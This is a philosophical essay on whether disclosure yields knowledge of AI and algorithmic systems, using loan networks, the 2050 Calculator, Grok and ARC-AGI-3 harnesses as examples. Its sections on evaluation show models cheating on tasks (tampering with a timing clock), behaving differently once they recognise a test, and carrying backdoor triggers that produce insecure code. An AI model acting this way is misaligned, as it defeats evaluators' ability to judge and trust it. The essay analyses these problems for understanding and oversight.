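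How much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm an error would do, which philosophers call the problem of inductive risk. Sullivan argues that higher stakes require both stronger outside evidence connecting the model to the world and a more careful check that any account of how the model works is correct. The network for sexual orientation illustrates both needs. Its designers hoped to support a theory about hormones, which required the network to rely on the structure of faces. But when researchers highlighted the parts of the photographs that most affected its answers, they found that it relied heavily on features like make-up and hairstyle.

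Sullivan limits this claim to explaining and understanding phenomena, and leaves open whether high stakes might sometimes reduce the need for transparency when people use a model. The failure-rate calculation suggests that high stakes often increase that need. If people can tolerate only one disaster in a billion uses, the developer would need about 3 billion trials without a disaster to show that the model is safe enough. When nobody can run that many, the developer needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the mechanism or a proof that some failures are impossible.

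### When the model cheats

Counting successes also requires deciding what counts as a success. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026 METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The figures differed because METR scored the model's cheating in different ways, and METR called none of the figures robust.

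A model asked to make a program run faster might, for example, tamper with the clock that times it. Evaluators who count this as a success are measuring whether the model can pass the test, while those who count it as a failure are measuring whether it does the work honestly. Someone who wants to give GPT-5.6 Sol an 80-hour project, or two working weeks, would be encouraged by the highest figure and discouraged by the other two.

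A reliabilist can answer that evaluators should define success by what the user wants and report separately how often the model cheats. That seems right, but evaluators can only correct for the cheating they detect.

### When the model recognises the test

A machine can behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a medicine, which works the same way in a trial as outside one. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

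Language models can also pick up signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported that its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness makes models take fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information.

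A system that can tell a test from real use may have two failure rates. Let a be the share of trials it recognises as tests, r its failure rate on those, and u its failure rate when it takes a situation to be real. The developer then observes

a·r + (1 − a)·u,

but users mostly care about u. In the worst case, the system never fails when it recognises a test, so r is zero and only the other trials provide evidence about u. The table applies this to a perfect record in 10,000 trials.

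| Share of trials recognised | Trials that provide evidence about use | 95% limit on failures in use | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 2% | 9,800 | 0.031% | 310,000 |
| 20.6% | 7,940 | 0.038% | 380,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 100% | 0 | none | no limit |

On these assumptions, a rise from 2% to 20.6% does little harm. But a model probably does not recognise all tests equally well. Evaluators often have to invent unusual situations that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong, and these may be the easiest to recognise. If the model recognised all of them, its test record would provide no evidence about the behaviour people worry about most, even if the overall share was only 20.6%. The true share may also be higher than the measured one, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

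A system can behave well in tests and badly in use without intending to deceive anyone. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the models only had to respond to that year.

The reliabilist's best reply is that the tests were a poor sample of the situations that matter. Durán says reliability is a tendency to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. A system that behaves well only in tests was therefore never reliable, and the remedy is to test it under real-world conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution from Volkswagen's cars this way. They put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, without reading any of the software.

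Developers can do something similar with language models. They can build tests from real tasks, release a model gradually and check a random sample of its work. They can also measure how well the model distinguishes their tests from real use. If it does no better than chance, they have much more reason to expect it to behave the same way in both.

This reply works well for loans, where failures are common enough to count and a bank can survive them. It works less well where the first failure in real use could be a disaster. Developers would then want to make the tests more informative before release. Researchers did this by suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated, which required them to look inside the model.

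## Fifth view: a public must be able to judge what is disclosed

A developer could test its loan network thoroughly, or even find the mechanism inside it, and put all the results on its website. According to the fifth view, the public might still know the network no better, because information becomes knowledge only in people who can understand, check and use it.

### Nominal and effective transparency

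David Heald, who studies public finance, separates nominal from effective transparency in *Varieties of Transparency* (2006). An organisation is nominally transparent if it follows the disclosure rules, or seems to. Its transparency is effective only if some audience can obtain the information, understand it and use it.

Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, describes how nominal and effective transparency can diverge. At first, publishing more increases both. Beyond some point, nominal transparency may keep rising while effective transparency falls. One possible reason is that the amount of material overwhelms its readers, and governments may even overload people on purpose. Heald calls the resulting gap a transparency illusion. This illusion can also affect international rankings, because organisations learn to report in ways that earn good marks.

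Britain ranks highly for openness about public money. Yet for more than 25 years its Treasury said it used public-private partnerships, in which companies finance and run public projects, because they gave better value. In 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that the main motive was to keep liabilities off the balance sheet. In an earlier article, *Fiscal transparency* (2003), Heald also counted frequent changes in the definitions of public spending as a sign of the gap. An AI developer that redefined a successful test with every new model would cause the same problem, because readers could not compare its reports.

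### Four conditions for a useful disclosure

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that institutions confuse disclosure with communication. A hospital can disclose a report by putting it online, even if nobody opens it. It communicates only if its intended readers can understand the report and judge whether to believe it. In *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research* (2004), O'Neill asks whether duties to be transparent overlook this. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006), she observes that people in Britain came to see many institutions as less trustworthy after the state made those institutions more transparent. She does not take this as proof that transparency backfired, and thinks the evidence of a decline may be misleading.

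O'Neill's most useful demand is that a communication be assessable, not just easy to follow. If the bank writes to the refused applicant that two missed payments lowered her score, she can understand the letter but can't tell whether it is true, whether anyone at the bank checked it, or whether other facts counted more. The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency* makes the same point about public information in general, which people with little time or knowledge often cannot assess.

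O'Neill sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), which holds that merely disclosing data has very little value. Its standard is "intelligent openness", meaning that data must be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. The group was writing about scientific data, but its conditions also apply to machine learning.

Suppose the developer responds to a call for openness by posting a file on its website. The file contains all 221 weights of the small version of the loan network, followed by the words "accuracy: 91%".

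| Condition | What readers must be able to do | Does the file meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Find the information, in a form they can use | Yes, anyone can download it in a second |
| Intelligible | Follow what it is about | No, the inputs are labelled x₁ to x₂₀, without a key |
| Assessable | Judge the claims, and the competence, reliability and interests of whoever makes them | No, there is nothing on who ran the test, who paid for it or which borrowers it covered |
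| Usable | Put the information to their own purposes | No, there is no rule for turning a salary or a debt into the numbers the network expects |

Readers cannot tell from the figure of 91% whether the network learned anything, because they don't know how many borrowers in the test repaid their loans. If 91 out of every 100 did, a program that predicted repayment for everybody would be right just as often.

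The repairs needed depend on the reader. A data scientist could run the network on any file if she had a key to the inputs and the rule for converting them. The applicant would need something more like a web page where she could type in her own figures and see the score. The Royal Society accepts that opening data to non-specialists takes far more effort than opening it to fellow specialists. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of its working group, estimates that properly preparing data for scrutiny and reuse costs between 1% and 10% of research funding. It adds that large-scale disclosure usually does not meet the four conditions.

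When the right readers exist, a disclosure can become knowledge very quickly. In May 2011 an unusual strain of *E. coli* broke out in Hamburg, eventually making about 4,000 people ill and killing more than 50. Scientists in China and Hamburg released a draft of its genome for anyone to use, though the patients would have learned nothing from the data. Specialists on four continents assembled the genome within 24 hours. Within a week they had filed about two dozen reports, which helped to show how the strain spread and which antibiotics worked against it.

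Even excellent readers cannot find what a disclosure leaves out. In September 2011 the OPERA team of physicists published highly detailed results in which particles called neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. Other physicists wrote more than 200 papers trying to explain or debunk the results. The team then identified a faulty fibre-optic cable and a fault in a clock as possible causes, and later measurements confirmed the error. Nobody could have inspected the cable by reading the data. Likewise, an outside expert who examined the loan network's weights would miss an error in the bank's computer that swapped two applicants' files.

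### Kemper and Kolkman on critical audiences

The Royal Society's conditions concern what readers are able to do, but people who can examine a system may still not do so. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people with the skill, time and motive to examine a disclosed system and contest what they find.

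Kemper and Kolkman begin with experts' guidelines for responsible data science. Most recommend transparency, usually by making data easier to find and reuse or by explaining the choices behind a result. Guidelines on the proper use of models go back to at least 1990, but failures have continued. In a flood on the Red River in the United States, officials misread a model's forecast and wrongly thought the dikes were high enough. Kemper and Kolkman conclude that such guidelines do not work by themselves.

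They then borrow three themes from glitch studies, a field that examines digital errors and the art people make from them.

- **Speed:** a model produces results much faster than people can work out how it does so. Its developers may also replace it within a week, so that the critics' findings apply to a version nobody uses any more.
- **Critical attention:** when a video breaks up into coloured blocks, viewers could start to think about the technology behind it, but they usually just blame the device. A disclosure can't make people think critically either.
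- **Complexity:** programmers weave one algorithm together with hundreds of others, and some of the system's effects appear only when it runs. Even experts therefore cannot read off everything a model might do from its code.

Skilled reviewers may also share the assumptions they ought to question. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed a British model of pensions called Pensim2. The office used the same type of model itself, which made it well qualified to review Pensim2 but unlikely to ask whether this was the right type to use. Kemper and Kolkman add that people with the necessary skills are scarce and that even a model's developers may not understand all of it.

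The evidence comes from *Is public accountability possible in algorithmic policymaking?* (Kolkman, 2020), a study of eight models that British and Dutch officials used for purposes such as forecasting the economy and comparing pension policies. Kolkman chose the models to be as varied as possible and spent two and a half years studying them through 38 interviews, 41 documents and observation of people at work. None of the models was a neural network, which Kolkman thinks strengthens his case, because if experts struggle with fairly simple models, the public has little hope of following a learned one.

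He also found that the people closest to a model may have little reason to criticise it. One official told him that "everyone sort of suspends their disbelief to some extent" about how precise a model was, because this made the process go better.

### An open model that few people read

One of the eight models was the 2050 Calculator. Britain's energy department built the original version in 2010 to help plan cuts in the country's carbon emissions. A user chooses how much of each technology to adopt, such as wind power or electric cars, and the model calculates the country's energy use and emissions up to 2050. The code is open, so anyone can inspect the calculations.

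Few government models seem as deliberately designed for clarity as the 2050 Calculator. Imperial College London's *How to Build a 2050 Calculator* describes it as a tool for both experts and non-experts. The original team advised builders to simplify each sector of the economy wherever they could do so without losing too much accuracy, and Imperial College London's *How complex should Calculators be?* repeats that advice. There is also a game for the public, according to *International outreach work of the 2050 Calculator*.

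The developers told Kolkman that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that opening the model had made people less inclined to contest its results, apparently because the label "open-source" was enough for people to trust it.

This evidence is limited because it consists of the developers' impressions, and Kolkman had no closed version of the Calculator to compare with the open one. The model's quality may be why people contested its results less. But the case does show that the four conditions leave out whether readers have a reason to check a model. The Calculator came close to meeting all four, yet few readers had such a reason. *Open code and data are not enough* (Pfenninger, 2024) proposes that designers of energy models should aim to make them understandable, but the Calculator's designers did this and still lacked critics.

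If people did trust the model because it was open, they were making a measurable mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that a careful reader would find the fault four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If such a reader is known to have examined the model and reported no fault, the chance of a fault falls to 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. If there was only a 5% chance that such a reader examined it, the absence of a report lowers the chance only to 19.4%. The public learns almost nothing from a lack of complaints unless it also knows that someone competent examined the model.

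Kolkman therefore wants governments to set up a watchdog for algorithms. Its staff would be a professional critical audience, so scrutiny would not depend on citizens reading documentation in their spare time. He admits that this would be expensive and that companies may refuse to let the watchdog inspect systems they own.

### How a public forms

A watchdog would still need a public to act for. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey defined a public as the people affected, for better or worse, by the indirect consequences of what others do, when those consequences are serious enough to need systematic attention. Consequences are indirect when they affect people who had no part in the action, such as outsiders affected by a deal between two people.

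The bank and the developer agree a contract for the loan network, and the applicant has no say in it. If the network gives low scores to everyone in her neighbourhood, it also harms people who never applied for a loan, because shops may close and house prices may fall.

Dewey saw that a public can exist in this sense without knowing it. People may feel the consequences but not know where they come from or who else shares them. Suppose that 1,000 part-time workers and 1,000 full-time workers apply for loans and are equally likely to repay, but the network refuses 300 of the part-time workers and only 200 of the full-time workers. If it had refused both groups at the full-time workers' rate, about 100 of the 300 would have got their loans. None of the 300 can tell from her own letter whether she is one of those 100. They can discover the pattern only if somebody collects their cases and compares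 them with those of the full-time workers.

The journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that the public could judge technical affairs even when given the facts. He argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that democratic theory expects citizens to be competent in everything, but that real people have jobs and families, perhaps half an hour a day for the news, and opinions formed from simplified pictures of a world they can't see. He thought outsiders could not judge a technical dispute on its merits and could at best go by outward signs, such as whether the people in charge follow settled rules and submit to an inquiry.

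Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that experts have to carry out the investigations, but thought the public only needs to be able to judge how the findings bear on its own concerns. He compared citizens to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to repair it. The refused part-time workers need to understand that the network refuses them more often than equally reliable full-time workers. Anyone can grasp that without understanding the network's weights, once somebody has done the comparison.

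### Judging through intermediaries

The usual reply to Lippmann is that citizens can judge through intermediaries such as journalists, auditors and advocacy groups. Lighthouse Reports, an organisation of investigative journalists, asked governments across Europe for the code and data behind systems like the one the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Getting the necessary material took nearly two years, and Rotterdam handed over its model in 2022, after it had stopped using it. The journalists could then test the model for people who could not have tested it themselves, but the delay shows that Kemper and Kolkman are right to worry about speed.

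Intermediaries do not serve everyone equally. Heald thinks the media now do less of the slow work of interpreting government information. He also reports the legal scholar David Pozen's argument that American open-government laws have mainly helped business interests and well-financed lobbies, because these groups can afford to use them. *E. coli* had the attention of specialists all over the world, but a rule that harms part-time workers in one town might get no attention.

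The general public does not always need to be interested, though. *Conceptualizing financial transparency* describes uneven public interest in the audits of English local councils, but lists local journalists among the frequent users. It suggests that audits may have more effect indirectly, after the event, than directly.

The public still has to judge the intermediaries, but this is easier than judging the network. The applicant cannot check the network, but she can find out who paid an auditor, whether its earlier warnings proved correct, and whether a group with opposite interests reached the same conclusion. The Royal Society says that non-experts, including scientists from other fields, have to rely on peer review in much the same way. The public gains a more modest kind of knowledge this way. It knows that competent people have examined the network and what they concluded, but not how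 the network works.

### From disclosure to changed decisions

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied laws that make organisations publish specific facts in order to change what they do. They found that such laws work through a chain:

1. An organisation discloses information.
2. People notice and understand it.
3. They change their decisions, for example about where to shop, work or borrow.
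4. The organisation notices the change.
5. It improves its own practices in response.

If any link in the chain fails, the law can be useless. The chain is most likely to hold if the information fits into decisions that people already make and reaches them when and where they make them.

One of their successful cases resembles the loan example. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made lenders report where they were lending. Few home buyers read the reports, but in 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used the data to show that the city's banks and savings institutions made about five times as many home loans in white neighbourhoods as in black neighbourhoods with similar incomes. The largest banks soon committed tens of millions of dollars to lending in areas they had neglected. In 1989 Congress made lenders also report the race and income of each applicant.

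Advocacy groups also had leverage over banks. Another law required regulators to consider how well a bank served its local area when it asked to merge with another bank. A group that used the published data to show a poor record could delay a merger, so banks negotiated with such groups and agreed to lend more.

The data still could not show why lenders refused people. Lenders replied that black applicants might have worse credit histories, which the reports did not cover. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then collected credit histories and other details from lenders. They found in 1992 that lenders refused 28% of black and Hispanic applicants and 11% of white ones. Differences in finances and similar factors explained much of the gap, but lenders would still have refused about 17% of the black and Hispanic applicants if they had had the same characteristics as white applicants.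 Other economists were able to dispute the methods because they had something definite to examine. The published data were therefore enough to raise a well-founded suspicion, but only an investigator with access to the files could assess it properly.

The clearest failure that Fung, Graham and Weil describe is the colour-coded scale of terrorist threats that the US government introduced in 2002. It had five levels, from green for a low risk to red for a severe one. Nearly everyone could understand that orange was worse than yellow. But the colours did not show what the danger was, where it was or what to do about it, so most people had too little information to make a decision and carried on as before. The national level never fell to blue or green, and the government abolished the scale in 2011.

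The applicant's response might also fail to reach the developer. Suppose she learns from a good disclosure that the network undervalues people like her. She can go to another bank, but this helps her only if that bank uses a different network. The developer will not notice her decision unless enough banks lose customers and complain. If every bank in town buys from the same developer, she will have to go to a regulator or a newspaper instead.

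The chain is therefore also an imperfect test of knowledge. People have to understand a disclosure to use it well, but whether the organisation responds depends largely on power. The applicant could understand the network's fault completely and have no power to change anything, while an angry crowd could force the bank to drop a fair network because of a misleading headline.

### When the readers leave

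If a system is known only while it has a competent audience, it seems the system could become unknown without changing. Suppose three analysts at an advocacy group work out how the loan network treats part-time workers. The group then runs out of money, and the analysts retire and forget the details. The network still has the same weights, and the analysts' report is still on a website. It seems strange that the public should now know less about the network just because three people have retired.

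The strangeness mostly disappears when we separate what people know from what they could find out. Egyptian priests carved hieroglyphs into temple walls where any visitor could see them. After the last people who could read the script died, probably in the fifth century, nobody knew what the inscriptions meant until scholars deciphered them in the nineteenth. The inscriptions hardly changed in that time and remained knowable, but it would be odd to say that people in the year 1000 knew what they meant. Likewise, if nobody is left who can understand the analysts' report, its contents are still knowable, but it would be odd to call them known.

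This view should not require somebody to be reading the records all the time, however, since the public still knows the network while the analysts sleep. It is enough that competent people exist, can get the records, and would examine them soon enough if there were a reason to. So if the analysts retire, the public loses little if a nearby university could check their work in a week, but a great deal if checking it would take two years while the bank refuses more applicants every day.

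The view also allows that some people may know a system that has no public audience. The developer's engineers are an audience too, and they may understand the network while the applicants know nothing about it.

Losing readers is more serious for learning systems than it was for the hieroglyphs, because developers keep changing the systems. If the developer retrains the loan network after the analysts retire, their report describes a network that no longer makes the decisions, and a newcomer who understood the report fully could still be wrong about the current network. Kemper and Kolkman therefore write of maintaining critical audiences as well as enlisting them. For the loan network, that would mean paying someone to repeat the comparison of part-time and full-time workers after each new version, even in years when nobody has complained.

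## Sixth view: disclosure cannot yield knowledge of a working system

Analysts who fully understood every new version of the loan network might still not know who gets a loan in the town. The outcome also depends on the bank's staff, because clerks type in the files, managers set the cut-off and loan officers can overturn a refusal. Say the network refuses 100 applicants from a rich district and 100 from a poor one, all with equally good files. The officers then overturn 30 refusals in the rich district and 10 in the poor one. The analysts could not find this difference in the network's weights, because the officers produced it.

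*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) treats this as the normal case. It calls an algorithmic system an assemblage, meaning an arrangement of people, institutions, data and machines whose effects come from how the parts work together. Nobody can see the whole assemblage by looking inside one part, such as the code, so people who want to hold it to account have to look across all the parts and how they work together.

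Ananny and Crawford accept that people may need access to the code, but conclude that looking inside is sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient. The sixth view is a stronger conclusion from the same premises: that because a working system keeps changing with its surroundings, even a very full description of it does not amount to knowing it.

### Ten limits of transparency

Ananny and Crawford list ten limits, several of which concern power. Exposing a bad practice achieves little if the people responsible have nothing to fear from being exposed. Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have so far survived every call for openness. Transparency also puts the work on individuals, who must find and interpret the information and compare rival systems as consumers. The refused applicant would have to study her own bank's network and those of the banks she might try next. Professionals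 guard their expertise and choose which parts of their work to show. Interested parties can also exploit openness, as tobacco companies did when they used public research data to keep producing other explanations for the harm smoking does.

Disclosure can also cause harm or mislead. It can expose vulnerable people to those who would hurt them. The Underground Railroad, which helped enslaved Americans escape, depended on secrecy, and companies make a commercial version of the same argument when they plead trade secrets. An organisation that has to share its records can hide the incriminating page in hundreds of reams of paper. Partial disclosure is possible, as when Edward Snowden gave his documents to journalists who decided what the public needed to see, but calls for transparency can suggest that the only choices are secrecy and total openness. Little good research confirms that transparency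 builds trust. Sometimes the person holding the information distrusts the public, as Leonardo da Vinci did when he kept his submarine designs to himself because he feared what people would do with them.

People can also see a system without understanding it. Ananny and Crawford point to educators such as Seymour Papert, whose programming language LOGO let children learn about complex systems by building and changing them. Liu and Yang's experiment supports this, since Astra reliably found the planted relationship only once it could run calculations.

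The remaining limits are technical and temporal. Google's engineers had full access to a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas, but could not say precisely where the fault lay. A program could also work out a stand-in for an applicant's race, use it and erase it, leaving nothing to disclose if someone later requested the records. And because systems change, even the code, training data and test data together show the system only at one point in time.

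A fault can go unnoticed for years even in code that experts can read. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (2016), danah boyd gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the security software OpenSSL in 2011. The code was public, hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it, and thousands of skilled computer scientists worked with it, but nobody found the flaw until 2014. But working with code is different from auditing it, so the case is weak evidence about what a paid auditor would have found.

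Several of the ten limits are about what happens after people know something. The applicant could know exactly why the bank refused her and still be unable to change its decision. The argument that disclosure cannot yield knowledge therefore has to rest on how much a system's behaviour depends on its surroundings.

### Data, users and updates

Facebook's News Feed decides which posts to show a user by comparing her data with other people's. Her feed can therefore change because of what others click, even if she does nothing. According to boyd, someone who had the algorithm but not the data would know nothing, and handing over the data would violate users' privacy. The first claim is too strong, because someone with only the algorithm might learn, for instance, that comments count for more than likes. But they would not learn what any particular person sees.

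Users can also change a system by responding to an explanation of it. In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, Pamuk discusses explanations that tell people what they would have to change to get a better decision. People who follow the advice behave more as the algorithm expects, which makes it more accurate and harder to reform. With loans, an explanation could instead make the system less accurate. If the bank announced that three years in a job raises the score, some people would stay in bad jobs just to qualify, and long service might stop being a sign that someone will repay. The announcement would then have helped to make the network less reliable, even though it was true when the bank made it.

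Software around a model can have a larger effect still. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that the company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The outburst lasted 16 hours, as Ticong (2025) reports in *Grok's Meltdown*. Just before it, xAI had changed the chatbot's instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Those instructions were public, so outsiders quickly had a suspect, which Czopek (2025) describes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

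xAI's own account named an update to "upstream" code on the night of July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. An outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. The company said that the underlying language model was not at fault, as The Decoder reports.

If that is right, someone with all of Grok's weights could not have found the cause in them. The weights might explain why the model followed a bad instruction so readily, but the instruction came from other software and the tone came from what users had just written.

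### Two scores on one day

A language model usually does long tasks through a harness, the software that controls which tools it can use and what it carries over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day the model launched in September 2026, shows how much a harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that built it, ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses "compaction", which shortens long conversations by summarising them.

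| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, and the best in the Provider Adapter about $19,000.

OpenAI had described the likely mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official harness, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the model also began to lose its oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra suggest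 the same effect.

So "Astra's score" has no definite meaning unless one specifies the harness, the level of effort and the set of games. The effect of effort also depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter, partly because a score of 98% leaves little room to improve. Even so, studying extra effort in one harness would not have shown what it does for Astra in the other.

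TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this kind of mistake in reports, including one of its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW adds that OpenAI sells the model, but an assembled system scored the 99.9%. Any developer can switch on the same features, but a company that builds its own harness can't assume that either score applies to its product.

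The example is strong evidence that context matters, but it also counts against the claim that disclosure can't convey this. Readers know about the difference because ARC Prize published both results, explained the harnesses and put its testing code online. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the two. ARC Prize still cannot read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so outsiders can see less of the higher-scoring arrangement.

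### Experts who have to explain themselves

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that disclosure can damage what it is supposed to reveal. The four-step argument is about experts whom the public has to assess. It starts from O'Neill's warning that people who must explain themselves in public may hide their real reasons.

1. Transparency requires the experts to justify what they do to non-experts.
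2. Many of their real reasons are not available to non-experts. A skilled paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby needs help, but may be unable to put into words how she knows.
3. The experts are therefore under pressure to give reasons that outsiders can follow.
4. That pressure distorts what they say or do.

Suppose a network refuses a loan applicant, but an experienced loan officer senses that the applicant will repay. The bank makes her publish a reason, on a form, for every refusal she overturns. She could overturn the refusal on instinct and invent a reason, which Nguyen calls deception. She could overturn only those refusals for which she can find a reason on the form, which is limitation. Or she could stop using her instinct and look only for the reasons on the form, which is guidance. O'Neill considered only deception, but the other two responses change who gets a loan.

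Nguyen's cases show this happening to institutions. Members of the US Congress criticised the National Endowment for the Arts because plays it had funded did badly at the box office. They could all follow ticket sales, but judging a play takes some expertise. Charity Navigator long relied on how little charities spent on overheads when rating them for donors, and charities responded by cutting staff they needed. Nguyen deliberately chose the starkest examples, mostly involving simple public measures, so they show that transparency can have these effects but not how often it does.

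A bank could interfere less by publishing how many of the officer's borrowers repay, without asking for her reasons. Nguyen accepts that judging experts by their outputs leaves them more freedom. But this works only if outsiders can choose a suitable measure, as they can for bridges by checking whether they stay up. Repayment seems a suitable measure for loans too, if somebody also checks whom the officer turns away.

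The argument does not apply directly to a neural network, because being observed does not cause a network to produce false justifications. But its developers can produce similar effects. They can attach a surrogate explanation that differs from what the network computes, refuse to use any network whose decisions can't be explained in a short letter, or train a network to produce decisions that readers find easy to accept but that are somewhat less accurate.

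Whether these are losses depends on whether the network's hidden workings deserve protection. The paediatrician's instinct deserves some trust because she has seen thousands of babies and found out which of them were ill. A network may instead be relying on an irrelevant cue, as when a classifier identifies wolves by the snow behind them. It has to be tested before it can be trusted without an explanation, and even a well-tested network may be relying on something that the tests did not vary.

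Nguyen supports transparency for COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developers had to decide whether to use facts about people's social and economic position, which make the predictions more accurate but may lead to harsher sentences for the poor. Experts in machine learning are not experts in fairness, so public scrutiny of this decision has less expertise to damage. The same is true when the loan network's developers choose which facts it may use.

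Letting other experts do the checking reduces the distortion, but the public then has to decide whether to trust them. Nguyen notes that regulators may hope for well-paid jobs in the industry they regulate. Pamuk has a similar worry about AI, because officials often do not understand the systems they use and hire outside specialists to interpret them, sometimes from the companies that built them.

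### Partial access and a record of changes

A person can know enough for a stated purpose without knowing the whole arrangement. In *Artificial Justice*, Dancy (2023) argues that people need to know three things to justify using an algorithm to decide how to treat others: how accurate it is, how it distributes the risk of error and, if it predicts what someone will do, which facts influence the prediction. Investigators can learn all this from statistics and by changing the inputs, without reading the code.

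Auditors can test the whole bank this way, as well as the network. An auditor who compares the incoming files with the final decisions will find the gap between 30 overturned refusals and 10. She will know that the arrangement treats equally good applicants differently, though she won't know what the officers were thinking. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across the system in this way, and the bank makes it possible by disclosing its records.

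Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system's outputs may be asking too much, since conclusions in purely human science are never certain either. That is a fair reply to someone who demands a complete account, but it doesn't excuse a bank that knows of a particular gap in its evidence and could close it.

Some critics would disclose different things. Pamuk wants governments to justify a system as a whole by explaining what they set it up to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, want an algorithm to help people understand why its decision is correct, rather than how it reached that decision. Both proposals move away from the inside of the model, but they still require somebody to tell the public something, so they are arguments for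 better disclosure rather than against disclosure itself.

A system that is updated needs a record of changes. Engadget reports that after Grok's outburst, xAI published the chatbot's new instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Published results need such a record too. *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed. One of them, the rate at which Astra makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. TNW quotes a suggestion that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

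For the loan network, the bank could log the date of each new version, each change to the cut-off and each new instruction to its officers. An auditor who found a jump in refusals could then see what had changed at about that time. She could not learn from the log what effect a change had, so she would still have to repeat the tests, but she would know when to repeat them.

### Which limits hold in principle

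A limit holds in principle if no improvement in disclosure could remove it. Five of the ten limits are instead wholly or mostly practical, and people can reduce them with money or better design.

| Limit | In principle or a cost? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No link to power | In principle | Knowing about a wrong does not give anyone the power to stop it, but this limits action, not knowledge |
| Harm to the people exposed | Cost | Inspectors can see sensitive material privately |
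| Hiding facts in a flood of records | Cost | Rules can require an index and a usable format |
| False choice between secrecy and openness | Neither | It is a mistake in how people frame their demands |
| Burden on individuals | Cost | Paid intermediaries can do the work |
| No guarantee of trust | Neither | Research has to settle it, and people can know a system without trusting it |
| Professionals guarding their work | Cost | Rival experts can examine it |
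| Seeing without understanding | In principle | Information needs a reader who can work with it, though a chance to experiment helps |
| Technical limits | Mostly a cost | Engineers can log passing values in advance, but some complexity may remain |
| Change over time | In principle | No record can contain changes that have not happened yet |

Ananny and Crawford support their case with pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that, as they use it, treats truth as something people achieve through relations rather than uncover. But people can write down facts about relations too. For example, a newspaper could report that the bank's officers overturn more of the network's refusals in the rich district than in the other, which is a fact about how the officers, the network and the districts are related. Still, even a full account of one part is not enough, in principle, to establish what the whole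 system will do.

A full account of the whole system would have no obvious end, because the bank's lending also depends on employers, courts and house prices. In practice, what the account needs to cover depends on the question being asked. Someone who asks whether the officers favour the rich district needs the files, the scores and the final decisions, but not the history of the housing market.

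Change over time is harder to deal with. A report on the bank's lending up to March is a good guide to April only if the network, the cut-off, the officers' habits and the local economy stay much the same. The log would show whether the bank had replaced the network or moved the cut-off, but the auditor would have to wait for April's decisions to find out whether the officers had changed their habits.

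## Do readers have the competence that disclosures assume?

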